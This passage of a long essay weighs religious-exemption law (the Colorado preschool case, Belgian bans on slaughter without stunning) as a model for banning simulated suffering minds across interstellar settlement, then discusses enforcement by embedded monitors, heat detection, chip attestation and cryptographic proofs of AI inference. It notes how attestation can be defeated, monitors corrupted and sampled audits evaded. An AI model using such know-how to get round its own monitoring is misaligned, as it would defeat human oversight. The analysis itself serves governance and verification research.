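The Supreme Court is now deciding how much a rule's exceptions prove, in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*. The case concerns a conduct condition attached to a share of public money. Colorado pays for up to 15 hours a week of preschool at schools that parents choose, including private ones, but a participating school must give children an equal opportunity to enrol regardless of, among other things, religious affiliation, sexual orientation and gender identity. Catholic preschools in the Archdiocese of Denver would not accept this for LGBT families, and they challenged their exclusion from the program. According to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026), the state's lawyer, Helen Norton, answered that religious preschools "remain free to teach their religious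 beliefs" and only have to meet the same conditions as every other publicly funded preschool.

The schools reply that the condition has many exceptions. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), their petition alleges that Colorado lets preschools admit only "children of color" or only "gender-nonconforming children". *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado* (Dunn, 2026) describes Justice Kavanaugh pointing out that schools may favour children whose parents will be more involved, which he thought "almost inherently discriminates against single-parent families". Colorado says the other admissions policies comply with its anti-discrimination law, and a federal appeals court agreed with the state in September 2025.

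Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Grants Review on When Religious Schools Can Be Excluded* (2026) lists the two questions the Court took up. The first is whether a challenger has to show either unfettered discretion or a categorical exemption for identical secular conduct. The second is whether the reasoning in *Carson v. Makin* (2022) applies only when a government excludes religious people explicitly. In *Carson*, the Court stopped Maine from withholding tuition aid from religious schools. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Maine rule and an earlier one from Montana were worded differently but that "their effect is the same", according to the National Constitution Center's *Public funding for religious preschools to face First Amendment test*. At the hearing on Colorado's law, Roberts said its effect was "pretty much the same", according to Dunn.

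The Court declined to consider overruling *Smith*, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) takes this to mean that it doesn't want to. The Court heard the case on November 3, 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools* reports that the justices seemed to favor the preschools, and Dunn, who is critical of Colorado, had the same impression. No ruling had been reported by early December.

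Both a loose and a strict test for which exceptions count against a rule could cause trouble. If any loosely similar exception is enough to strike down a rule, very few long rules will survive. NACo, the association of American counties, warns that the case could make it harder to enforce ordinary zoning and public health rules. But if only an identical exception counts, a careful drafter could have saved the Hialeah ordinances, since feeding a rabbit to a greyhound is not identical to sacrificing a chicken. The approach in the Newark case avoids both problems better than counting similarities would.

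Kavanaugh thought Colorado could easily let its Catholic preschools keep their policy, because they are only 34 of the state's more than 2,000 preschools and every family could still find a suitable one. Norton answered that preschools are not interchangeable, because a family may need one that opens early or is near a neighbour who can help. Colorado, she said, wanted "equal opportunity, not some opportunity". Whoever is right, a child turned away from one preschool can go to another, but a mind created inside a hell has nowhere else to go, so exempting its makers always leaves a victim.

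Another case this term concerns whether a restricted group has an adequate substitute. A Catholic group wants to build a shrine to the Virgin Mary beside its church in Park Hills, Kentucky. The local government approved the plan and neighbours sued (Duncan, 2026). Kentucky's supreme court held that refusing permission would not violate the federal law on religious land use, because the group could build a smaller shrine on a different plot. Religion Clause's *Cert. Petition Filed in RLUIPA Zoning Case* (2026) describes this as a finding of no substantial burden. In effect, the judges estimated a high r for the group. The U.S. Supreme Court has scheduled argument for January 20, 2027 (*Missionaries of Saint John the Baptist, Inc., Petitioner v. Joel Frederic*, 2026).

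Two more cases, scheduled for December 7 and 9 on the U.S. Supreme Court's calendar (2026), concern when people may challenge a rule. In one, parents object to a Washington state policy on runaway children who seek gender transition, and the state replies that they can't sue unless their own children are in its custody. In the other, a Jewish man who wanted to hold a religious gathering at home says officials in University Heights threatened him. According to the National Constitution Center's *Four cases to watch in the Supreme Court's next term*, the issue is whether he must wait for the city's final decision on his land even though the threats have already deterred him from worship. A community many light-years away would be in a similar position if it could contest a condition only after losing its share.

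### Slaughter without stunning

The closest parallel to a ban on suffering minds comes from Belgium. European Union law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, so that the animals feel less. Member states may exempt religious slaughter, but they may also adopt stricter rules. Jewish law requires the animal to be uninjured when the knife reaches it, and many rabbis regard stunning as an injury. Muslim authorities disagree about stunning, and some accept it if the animal would recover.

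In 2017 the Flemish parliament decided to end the exemption from 2019. It offered reversible stunning as a substitute, in which an electric shock knocks the animal out without killing it, so that it still dies from the cut, as the rite requires. This method was not yet practical for cattle, so the decree allowed stunning them immediately after the cut. Wallonia, the French-speaking region, passed a similar decree.

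Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the Flemish decree, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, recommended that it rule for them, but in December 2020 the court upheld the decree. It accepted that the decree limited religious freedom, but held that the limit affected only one aspect of the rite and served a legitimate aim, animal welfare. The court relied on a scientific consensus that stunning is the best way to reduce suffering at the time of killing. It also noted that Flanders had not banned imports, so believers could still buy meat from animals slaughtered elsewhere without stunning.

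The challengers had pointed out that hunters and anglers don't stun their prey. The court replied that hunting and recreational fishing produce very little meat and would make no sense if people had to stun the animals first. An American court applying *Hialeah* or *Tandon* would probably have given the objection more weight, because a deer shot in the stomach suffers however little meat it supplies. The court's reply has some force, because a parliament may regulate slaughterhouses before it regulates hunting. But many believers could just as fairly say that their rite makes no sense if the animal has to be stunned first.

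The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled on both Belgian decrees in February 2024 and unanimously found no violation. The European Convention on Human Rights permits limits on religious practice only for listed purposes, and animal welfare is not one of them. The court treated it as part of "public morals", which is listed, reasoning that morals change and that many people now care about animals. It gave weight to the fact that the parliaments had consulted religious groups and looked for an alternative.

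The decrees did well on the criterion of purpose and partly well on justification, but their effect was very uneven. A Muslim who accepts reversible stunning lost almost nothing, while an observant Jew whose rabbi rejects all stunning could no longer get local kosher meat. Parliament designed the substitute that was supposed to preserve the rite, but it was the people who practised the rite who knew whether it did.

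Both courts were also judging a ban in one place, when believers could get meat from another. In 2000 the human rights court ruled against a strict Orthodox Jewish association in France that wanted to do its own slaughtering, partly because its members could get suitable meat from Belgium. If every country copied the Flemish decree, believers would have nowhere to import the meat from, and the ban would burden them far more. While imports remain possible, they also weaken the case for the ban, because they move some of the suffering to another country. A ban on suffering minds would apply everywhere, so the grantor has to justify it to a community that can't get what it wants elsewhere.

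The wording of a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter reveals very little about its purpose. Germany introduced this requirement in April 1933, less than three months after Hitler came to power, as part of the persecution of Jews, but someone who sincerely cared about animals could have written much the same law. Scalia's advice to ignore motives works well for a law like Hialeah's, whose exceptions reveal its purpose, but a general law can be used against a group when only that group needs to do what it forbids.

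### A checklist for the grantor

Before attaching a ban to anyone's share, the grantor can put these questions to itself, and critics can put them to the grantor.

| Question | Sign of a fair rule | Sign of exclusion in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ban cover the same suffering when the majority causes it? | It applies to the grantor's own farms, prisons and simulations | Only a minority has to change anything |
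| Who wrote it? | People who will live under it, after hearing the communities affected | A rival for the same resources, in a hurry |
| What exceptions exist? | Each one serves the being that would suffer | They protect habits or profits, or depend on an official's favour |
| Is there a less restrictive rule? | The community helped to look for substitutes | Nobody looked |
| How much is left? | The community's own account of r, with an outside check | The grantor's guess |
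| Can the community challenge the ban? | Yes, before any penalty and before neutral judges | Only after it has lost its share |

The sample clause drafted earlier does badly on the first question because it begins "No holder of a share", which leaves out the grantor and anyone on Earth who lives under older laws. It should bind everybody, but then the majority would have to examine its own conduct, beginning with farming. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. A pig is far above the clause's 1 percent threshold for consciousness. Cattle slaughtered without stunning may bleed for up to two minutes while conscious, and a pregnant sow in a crate may be unable to turn around for months. A grantor that bans simulated hells but still allows sow crates will have trouble explaining the purpose of its ban.

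Punishment and experiments raise a similar difficulty. If the grantor's own prisons hold people in isolation for decades, the grantor has to apply the cap on severity to those prisons before applying it to the Tribunal's. Or suppose the grantor's scientists evolve digital animals by letting the weaker ones starve. The Seeders, who may not fill a planet with real animals, could fairly complain that a laboratory was doing the same thing with a trillion simulated ones.

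When a majority applies the ban to itself, what it gives up is useful evidence of its motives. If it gives up cheap meat in order to forbid severe suffering, it probably does care about suffering. A majority that gives up nothing may care too, but the community it restricts has no particular reason to believe that.

The second question is easier to answer well if the grantor settles the text early. Hialeah's council acted after the church had announced its plans. A grantor that agrees on a ban before it knows which communities will apply for shares will find it harder to aim the ban at one of them. It will also know less about how the ban burdens them, so it should hear objections afterwards and be willing to add substitutes.

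The search for a milder rule should start with the substitutes in the previous section. A ban on all simulated punishment would fail the test if banning only punishment that someone feels would protect the same minds. But the milder rule must actually protect them, and a rule that allowed a hell only for volunteers would not if the hell's makers could design minds that would volunteer.

### A fair ban that leaves nothing

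Suppose a grantor passes every item. It has closed its industrial farms and reformed its prisons, and its scientists stop their simulations before any creature in them can suffer. The only exceptions it has added are for treatment and real consent. A sect that wants a star only to power a hell made its case at the hearings and lost. The sect now owns a star it has no use for, and its r is zero.

On one view, the grantor has excluded the sect, whatever the rule is called. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh argued in *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000) that whether something is an opportunity depends on the person it is offered to. If her culture rules it out, she has no real opportunity, even if others could take it. So a star without a hell is no real opportunity for the sect. The grantor knew what the sect would lose under the ban, because the sect explained it at the hearings. On this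 view, the ban also meets the definition of exclusion in disguise given at the start of this discussion.

Brian Barry, another political theorist, gave the opposing argument in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Nearly every law is harder on some people than on others. Speed limits bother people who like to drive fast, and laws against child abuse restrict paedophiles more than anyone else, but this does not make them unfair. Barry argued that a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter likewise leaves Jews and Muslims free to follow their religion, though some of them may have to stop eating meat. He was generally suspicious of exemptions because he thought the reasons for a law are usually either strong enough to apply to everyone or too weak to justify the law at all.

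Barry reaches his conclusion too quickly in cases like that of the 130 tea drinkers, where an exemption would sacrifice almost nothing. His argument is stronger in the case of the hell, because an exemption there would take from the victims everything the ban was meant to protect. I don't think a ban made for these reasons is unfair to the sect. But the reasons don't raise r above zero, so the grantor should tell the sect openly that it expects the share to be worthless to them, and should not count the sect among the communities it has satisfied.

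A ban still differs from exclusion in practice, though the sect's founders may not care. Exclusion is a judgment on the members, that people with such aims may not own a star, whereas a ban leaves them the star and forbids one use of it. If some members or their grandchildren lose interest in the hell, they can start building something else immediately, without asking anyone to certify that they have changed. By contrast, Latter-day Saints in Idaho could not vote even after their church had renounced polygamy.

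A critic could answer that persecutors have always left people free to change their minds. Augustine's followers also wanted heretics to revise their aims, and punished them until they did. Granting a share that is worthless to its holder does resemble this, because it puts pressure on belief even if nobody intends it. But the grantor can make sure that nothing else depends on the belief. The sect keeps its title to the star even if it preaches eternal torment for a million years, and nobody punishes it for keeping its views.

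The sect can test the grantor's sincerity by watching what happens to the idle star. If the grantor takes it back for lack of use and gives it to the neighbours, the sect has lost its share because of what it wanted. Leaving the star idle deprives everyone who could have used it. That loss is tiny for a single star, but if the sect's share were a tenth of the galaxy, the neighbours would press hard for it. The grant should therefore state from the start that disuse is no ground for taking a share away.

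## Detecting and stopping violations across interstellar distances

Even a fair ban protects nobody if a community can break it without being noticed or stopped. Suppose the temple builders settle at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, and a century later start the simulated hell they had promised not to build. The first light that could reveal the violation takes 4.37 years to reach the grantor on Earth. If the grantor understands it at once and sends ships at half the speed of light, they take another 8.74 years to arrive, by which time the hell has run for 13 years.

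The *harm window* is the shortest time a violation can last when the enforcer has to come from outside:

harm window = d/c + d/v

Here d is the distance, c the speed of light and v the speed of the ships. Any time the grantor spends interpreting the evidence, arguing about it, building ships and winning a fight adds to the window. Faster ships shorten the window, but no ship can outrun light, so it never falls below 2d/c, or 8.74 years for Alpha Centauri.

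The delay is far worse for digital minds that run a thousand times faster than human brains.

| Distance of the community | Harm window, ships at half light speed | Time a victim experiences at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.37 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 13 years | 13,000 years |
| 100 light years | 300 years | 300,000 years |
| 50,000 light years (far across the Milky Way) | 150,000 years | 150 million years |

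At that speed an eighty-year life lasts 29 days. The temple builders could create a sinner, torment him for a lifetime and delete him about 160 times over before the ships from Earth arrived. Fear of punishment might deter them from starting, but punishing them afterwards would not help the minds they had already deleted.

### The cosmic horizon

For some places the harm window is infinite. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and galaxies that gravity doesn't bind to ours are moving away. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the *event horizon* as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Ours lies at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from galaxies at that distance reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, have already crossed it. We see them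 as they were long ago, and nothing sent from here today will ever reach them.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses "affectable universe" for the region we can still influence, which contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly a twentieth of those we can observe. A grantor can police much less than that. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the radius of the affectable universe, R, as a travel budget that each stage of a mission uses up. Settlers who travel at a fraction v of light speed can eventually get as far as vR. For a message from a new colony to reach home, they have to stop sooner, so the home galaxy will never see the most distant colonies being founded.

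The same budget shows how far enforcement can reach. The settlers' journey, the light that carries the evidence home and the enforcers' journey all have to fit into it:

d/v + d + d/v = R, so d = vR/(2 + v)

At half light speed, settlers can reach 0.5R and enforcers only 0.2R. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so enforcers sent from home can reach about 6 percent of the space that settlers can, even if the violation begins on the day the settlers land.

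Cosmic expansion would not put a share inside the Milky Way out of reach, because gravity holds the galaxy and its nearest neighbours together. But in the division that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a minority gets every reachable galaxy except our own, and nobody from the Milky Way could ever enforce a condition across most of that share.

### What a distant observer can see

The most dependable sign of a large civilisation is its heat. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced society might surround its star with structures that collect the light. This arrangement is now called a Dyson sphere, though it would more likely be a swarm of satellites than a solid shell. Energy doesn't disappear when it is used, so the structures must give it off as infrared radiation. Astronomers can measure this waste heat to estimate how much energy the civilisation uses (Wright, 2023,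 *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*).

Heat also sets a ceiling on ordinary computing. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a Dyson sphere that does nothing but compute, Wright derives a maximum rate of

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

operations a second, where L is the star's power output, T the temperature of the sphere and T* that of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 comes from the entropy that radiation carries, and the last bracket is the usual limit on the efficiency of a heat engine. A sphere at room temperature around a star like the Sun could manage about 1.7 × 10^47 operations a second. Larger, colder spheres could do more, and Wright's earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), puts the ceiling for the Sun at around 10^49.

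Landauer's limit applies only to irreversible operations, which erase information. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, might in principle do more with the same energy, though Wright notes that it would still have to get rid of the heat from correcting its errors. A grantor that relied on the limit could therefore underestimate how much a community was computing.

A worse problem is that the computers would give off the same heat whatever they were simulating, so an observer couldn't use it to tell a simulated hell from a harmless simulation of the same size. A simulated hell may also give off too little heat to notice. Suppose, as a guess, that simulating one mind takes 10^18 operations a second. At Landauer's limit and room temperature, simulating a trillion tormented minds would take about 3 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. The Sun emits more than 10^17 times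 as much. Even if the community's computers were a million times less efficient, the hell would use less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output.

Real searches are nowhere near that sensitive. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) searched for Dyson spheres by combining distances from the Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from the WISE space telescope. Of the roughly 270,000 stars it covered within 326 light years, fewer than about 2 in 100,000 could have a room-temperature sphere capturing 90 percent of the star's light. For the 290 million stars within about 16,000 light years, the limit was weaker, at 8 in 10,000, because WISE misses fainter sources. The limits are also weaker for less complete spheres, which are easy to confuse with natural dust, and the search didn't consider any that capture less than 1 percent of the light. The hell of a trillion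 minds at Landauer's limit would be about 10^15 times fainter than a sphere capturing 1 percent.

False alarms are also a problem. *Project Hephaistos II* (Suazo et al., 2024) searched about 5 million stars and found seven candidate Dyson spheres, all small red stars that gave off more infrared light than expected. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik et al., 2026) observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost exactly behind the star. The WISE infrared images used in the original search were too blurred to separate the two.

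The 2024 search's estimate was that only a few candidates would be chance overlaps with background galaxies. This estimate came from applying the odds of an overlap to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at long wavelengths, but as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, some of those stars may have been detected only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. An inspector who starts from a list of suspicious stars could make the same mistake, since anything that looks like a violation also puts a star on the list.

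A future grantor will have sharper telescopes and will know where it sent the settlers. It could check a community's reports by measuring whether more heat comes from around its star than the declared computers can explain. This might expose suffering inflicted on the scale of a planet, but heat from farms and furnaces would hide a violation that used only a few gigawatts.

### Policing from home, from next door and on the spot

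Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes disasters that could destroy a galactic civilisation. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. Stone's sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, compares several ways to prevent such disasters, and a grantor could try each of them to prevent a hell.

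Under remote policing, a central enforcer limits how many resources anyone else may own and uses its own much larger holdings to stop anyone who exceeds the limit. This could work against a disaster that takes the energy of a star to set off, but not against a hell that runs on 3 gigawatts, because any share worth having includes far more power than that. The enforcer would also face the full harm window, and communities might never accept it. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) observes that states have resisted new international bodies with authority over them. The United States, for instance, has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because the treaty created an authority to govern seabed mining. Haqq-Misra also thinks communication delays may make some local autonomy unavoidable on interstellar missions.

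Violations could be stopped sooner if neighbouring communities watched one another. If a community 100 light years from Earth has a neighbour as close as Alpha Centauri is to us, the harm window falls from 300 years to 13. But the neighbour still sees little except heat unless the community lets it in. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives states a right to visit one another's installations, though Haqq-Misra doubts that anyone could use it over interstellar distances. The neighbour also has to be willing to act. Stone worries that among billions of civilisations a few will decide that the shared rule is silly and break it together. Neighbours have even less incentive to enforce a ban on hells than a ban on causing vacuum decay, because vacuum decay would kill them, whereas they lose nothing by ignoring a nearby hell.

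An embedded monitor, which travels with the community, removes most of the delay, but it still has to be very close to the computers. If it is as far from them as the Earth is from the Sun and switches them off by radio, almost 17 minutes pass between the start of a violation and the shutdown. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience more than eleven days of suffering in that time. A monitor built into the computers could prevent the suffering by checking each program before it runs and refusing any that isn't on an approved list.

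Stone's sequel quotes a gentler version of built-in oversight from Jacob Watts, in which a machine intelligence is spread through a civilisation's equipment. To protect people's privacy, it would instantly delete everything it saw that was irrelevant to the danger. It would have little power of its own, but would alert others when something was wrong. An alert would be enough for a danger that takes decades to prepare, but not for a hell, because help is at least 13 years away. The monitor therefore needs the power to stop a program by itself, but it doesn't need to govern the community in any other way.

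### Does the monitor have to be a god?

Stone's case for strict oversight rests on large numbers. If each of N star systems has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a hundred million systems and a one-in-a-million chance for each, about a hundred of them would cause one every century. Stone concludes that a galactic governance system would have to meet six requirements, which apply to astronomical suffering as well as to galaxy-ending disasters:

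1. It spreads ahead of settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to disaster or astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe every activity that might lead there.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations and work with them or extend itself to them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God", and that it might be necessary to create such a superintelligence before anyone settles another star. Stone also admits the result sounds authoritarian.

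Several readers thought this too gloomy. Lukas Finnveden replied that if settlement would predictably end in disaster, people would probably find a solution, such as AI monitors that travel with settlers and stop them from doing certain things, an idea another commenter had already suggested. He also expects interstellar settlement to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will come first, leaving plenty of time to work out the details if people succeed in aligning the AI. Stone agreed with most of this but could imagine AI speeding up technology more than wisdom, so that ships leave too soon.

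The replies are more convincing for a ban on hells than for vacuum decay, because enforcing the ban doesn't require everything on Stone's list. A monitor that allows only approved programs doesn't have to foresee every route to suffering. It also doesn't have to police aliens. The second and fourth requirements remain very hard to meet, because a community might build a computer that the monitor never detects, or corrupt the monitor itself.

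A monitor that sometimes fails is also worth much more against hells than against vacuum decay. A single case of vacuum decay would destroy everything in its path, while a hell harms the minds inside it and leaves other star systems unharmed. If one star system in a thousand would contain a hell without monitors, and one in a million would with them, then monitors would reduce the number of hells among a hundred million systems from 100,000 to 100. The monitors would still have failed by Stone's standard, even though they prevented 99.9 percent of the hells.

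### Agreeing before departure

A monitor sent after settlers have left would have to catch up with them. Stone points out that the first interstellar ships will probably be slow, so later, faster ones could overtake them. If settlers travel at speed u and a monitor follows T years later at a higher speed v, it catches them uT/(v − u) years after its own launch.

Settlers who leave at 1 percent of light speed are one light year away after a century, and a monitor launched then at half light speed overtakes them in about two years. If they travel at 40 percent of light speed, the monitor takes 400 years to catch them, 200 light years from home. If they travel as fast as the monitor, it reaches their destination a century after they do, and their society will have developed without monitoring in the meantime.

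Catching up with the settlers may not be enough. Stone imagines inviting them to join the governance system, but concedes that the idea has "bad vibes" and that they might be able to defend themselves. Before the settlers leave, the grantor can make accepting the monitor a condition of receiving the ships and the star, but afterwards it can only ask them to give up an independence they already have.

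Any condition that depends on a monitor embedded among the settlers must be settled before the ships leave, including what the monitor may inspect and what it may stop. Ideally, the monitor would arrive first and build the initial power plants and computer factories itself, so the settlers would have no machines from before its arrival to hide. Terms that need no monitor, such as where a border runs, can be settled later.

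A community that waits to leave with a monitor may lose stars to a rival that leaves early without one, so the agreement has to cover everyone able to launch. Preventing a single unauthorised departure from the solar system is hard, but much easier than policing the star systems that the travellers' descendants might settle.

### Attack and defence between the stars

An outside enforcer may eventually have to use force, and its chances then depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Stone originally expected attack to win because destroying things has always been easier than building them, and nuclear weapons could destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to create, but he leans towards defence in the sequel. Finnveden also puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50 percent, because a defender can keep moving things unpredictably, making them hard to hit from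 far away.

Rob Wiblin, the *80,000 Hours* podcast host, makes a detailed case for defence, based on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. His example is a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. If one side could coordinate lasers across its galaxy, they might deliver, every second, a thousand times the energy needed to blow the Earth apart, and no warning could arrive before the beam. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and would have to predict where it would be when the beam arrived, 2.5 million years after firing.

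Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than the light from their launch, so the defender can see them coming and only has to nudge them off course. Invasion fleets are at the greatest disadvantage because they have to stop at their destination. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that the ships must carry fuel for braking, and that accelerating this fuel takes more energy. Wiblin adds that their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge compares attacking a civilisation scattered among billions of moving habitats to trying "to punch holes in a fog", because it would be so hard to destroy.

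Neighbouring stars are much closer together than galaxies, which reduces the defender's advantage. Wiblin estimates that a projectile fired from the other galaxy at 90 percent of light speed would allow up to 250,000 years of warning. One fired from Alpha Centauri would allow about six months. Dodging would still work. A gunner there sees us as we were 4.37 years ago, and her laser takes another 4.37 years to arrive. In that time, a habitat that pushes itself in an unpredictable direction with a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity moves about 38 million kilometres, a hundred times the distance to the Moon. Planets and the largest structures around a star can't dodge like this. A community might well want to build its biggest computers as structures of this kind, so staying safe could make it much less efficient.

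If defence has the advantage, the grantor can't dislodge a community that has prepared itself, so it can't enforce a ban without a monitor. Wiblin suggests that negotiation or trade might be a better way to get a distant civilisation to stop doing something. That may be true, but each exchange of messages with Alpha Centauri takes 8.74 years, during which the hell keeps running. Strong defences also make it harder for a greedy neighbour to use the ban as a pretext to conquer an honest community.

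If attackers have the advantage over defenders, the grantor could destroy a hell from a distance, but this would also kill the temple builders' children and the tormented minds. Its evidence might also be no better than the infrared glow of those two red stars. To rescue anyone, its ships would have to stop, and the community would see them braking early enough to hide the hell or delete its victims. Communities could also threaten one another, and any of them might strike first against a suspicious neighbour.

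An embedded monitor is already in place when a dispute begins. If it arrived first and controls the power supply, it has the advantages that Wiblin attributes to a defender, including up-to-date information and nearby industry. Strong defences would then help to uphold the ban. But they would equally protect a monitor that no longer followed its terms, because the settlers could not expect rescue from outside.

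## Proving compliance by cryptography and secure hardware

An embedded monitor that admits only licensed programs has to identify the program each computer is about to run. The grantor, light-years away, has to decide whether to believe the monitor's reports. Cryptographers and chip designers have built tools for both tasks, mostly so that customers can check what a distant data centre does with their data. These tools work on declared machines and programs, but they help much less with undeclared computers and can't correct a bad definition of suffering.

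### Attestation

Attestation establishes which program a chip has loaded:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, a secret number that even the owner should be unable to read. It also publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check signatures made with the private one.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
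3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the hash and that number. Without the random number, the owner could keep sending last year's report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the published keys and the hash against the list of licensed programs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has the main parts of this chain. The factory fuses keys into the chip, the start-up process checks the signature on the chip's basic software, and a protected area of the computer's main processor verifies the reports. For the temple builders at Alpha Centauri, the random number would have to come from the local monitor, because one sent from Earth would take years to arrive.

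A signed report doesn't show that the program is harmless, and anyone who obtains the signing key can forge one. Owners with physical access to their machines have defeated attestation before, and a community would have centuries alone with its machines. Ansari thinks attestation that could withstand a hostile state still needs research, and argues for requiring tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections. The chip wouldn't have to be unbreakable as long as opening it left traces, but someone would have to inspect it to find them.

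### Proofs that a computation took place

A succinct proof removes the need to trust the chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how it works. The prover writes the whole computation as equations and calculates every intermediate value. It then commits to those values by publishing a fingerprint of them, so it can't change them later. Finally, it convinces the verifier that the values satisfy all the equations. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing else about them.

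The verifier can do this without repeating the work because of a method called sumcheck. Suppose the prover holds the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

produces the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, the line 8 + x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this line gives 8 and 9, which add up to 17 as claimed. The verifier now picks a random x, say 5, where the line gives 13. The prover has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 13, a sum with half as many terms. It sends the line −2 + 17y, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 13. The verifier picks y = 3 and gets 49, so it only has to confirm that f(5, 3) = 49, a single value that it can check against the commitment.

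A prover who falsely claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line, such as 8 + 4x. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier happens to pick the crossing point, the prover has another false sum to defend, and the last check exposes it. Real systems pick from so many numbers that the chance of hitting the crossing point is negligible. A sum of a trillion terms takes only 40 rounds.

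Producing these proofs takes the prover a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues list an earlier system that needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) through a language model with 13 billion parameters. In September 2026, *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, still described the overhead for the largest models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability".

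Two systems published in November cost far less. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents, and one ordinary processor core can check the result in 19 seconds. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and would leak a secret model after about 20,000 proofs. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. According to Solberg, FlashProve keeps the model secret and handles a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for any given token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

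If proving a computation takes 50 times as much computing as the computation itself, a community that proved everything would use 98 percent of its computing on proofs. The temple builders might not mind, since they want a limited number of temples. For a community that wants as many happy minds as possible, r would fall to about 0.02, which is close to exclusion.

The verifier can instead ask for proofs of a random sample. If a fraction p of the records are false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

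1 − (1 − p)^k.

By this formula, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 percent of reports are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. But if a community runs a billion programs a year, 0.1 percent is a million programs. If only one report in a million is false, catching one with the same confidence takes 3.2 million proofs, which adds about 16 percent to the community's computing if all programs are the same size. Even then, a single false report among the billion, which is enough to hide a program that runs a hell, would escape detection more than 99 percent of the time.

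Sable also only proves calculations in whole numbers, while AI models normally use rounded decimals, so Solberg had to convert the model. The converted version had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. For the newer models he tried, conversion hardly changed scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. If the temple builders are digital, they would have to live as converted versions of themselves, and some might say that a copy which would choose a different word about one time in seven is a different person.

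Digital people also learn, so their parameters keep changing, and proofs about training take more computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses less computation by certifying only how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. Proving the calculations it covers takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The certificate would show how a digital child performs after training, but not what happened to her during it.

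Proposals for AI agreements often use a check that takes less computation, in which the verifier reruns part of the declared work and compares the results. If the program contains a suffering mind, rerunning it could cause the suffering again. A succinct proof may not avoid this problem, because Sable's prover goes through the whole model twice and recalculates values it has no room to store. If consciousness depends only on performing the right computations, producing the proof might repeat the experience. This is a reason to prove as much as possible about a program before anyone runs it.

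### Proofs about every possible run

*Formal verification* proves that a program meets a specification on every possible run. Someone writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make the method common, because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so an AI can safely make mistakes when writing one.

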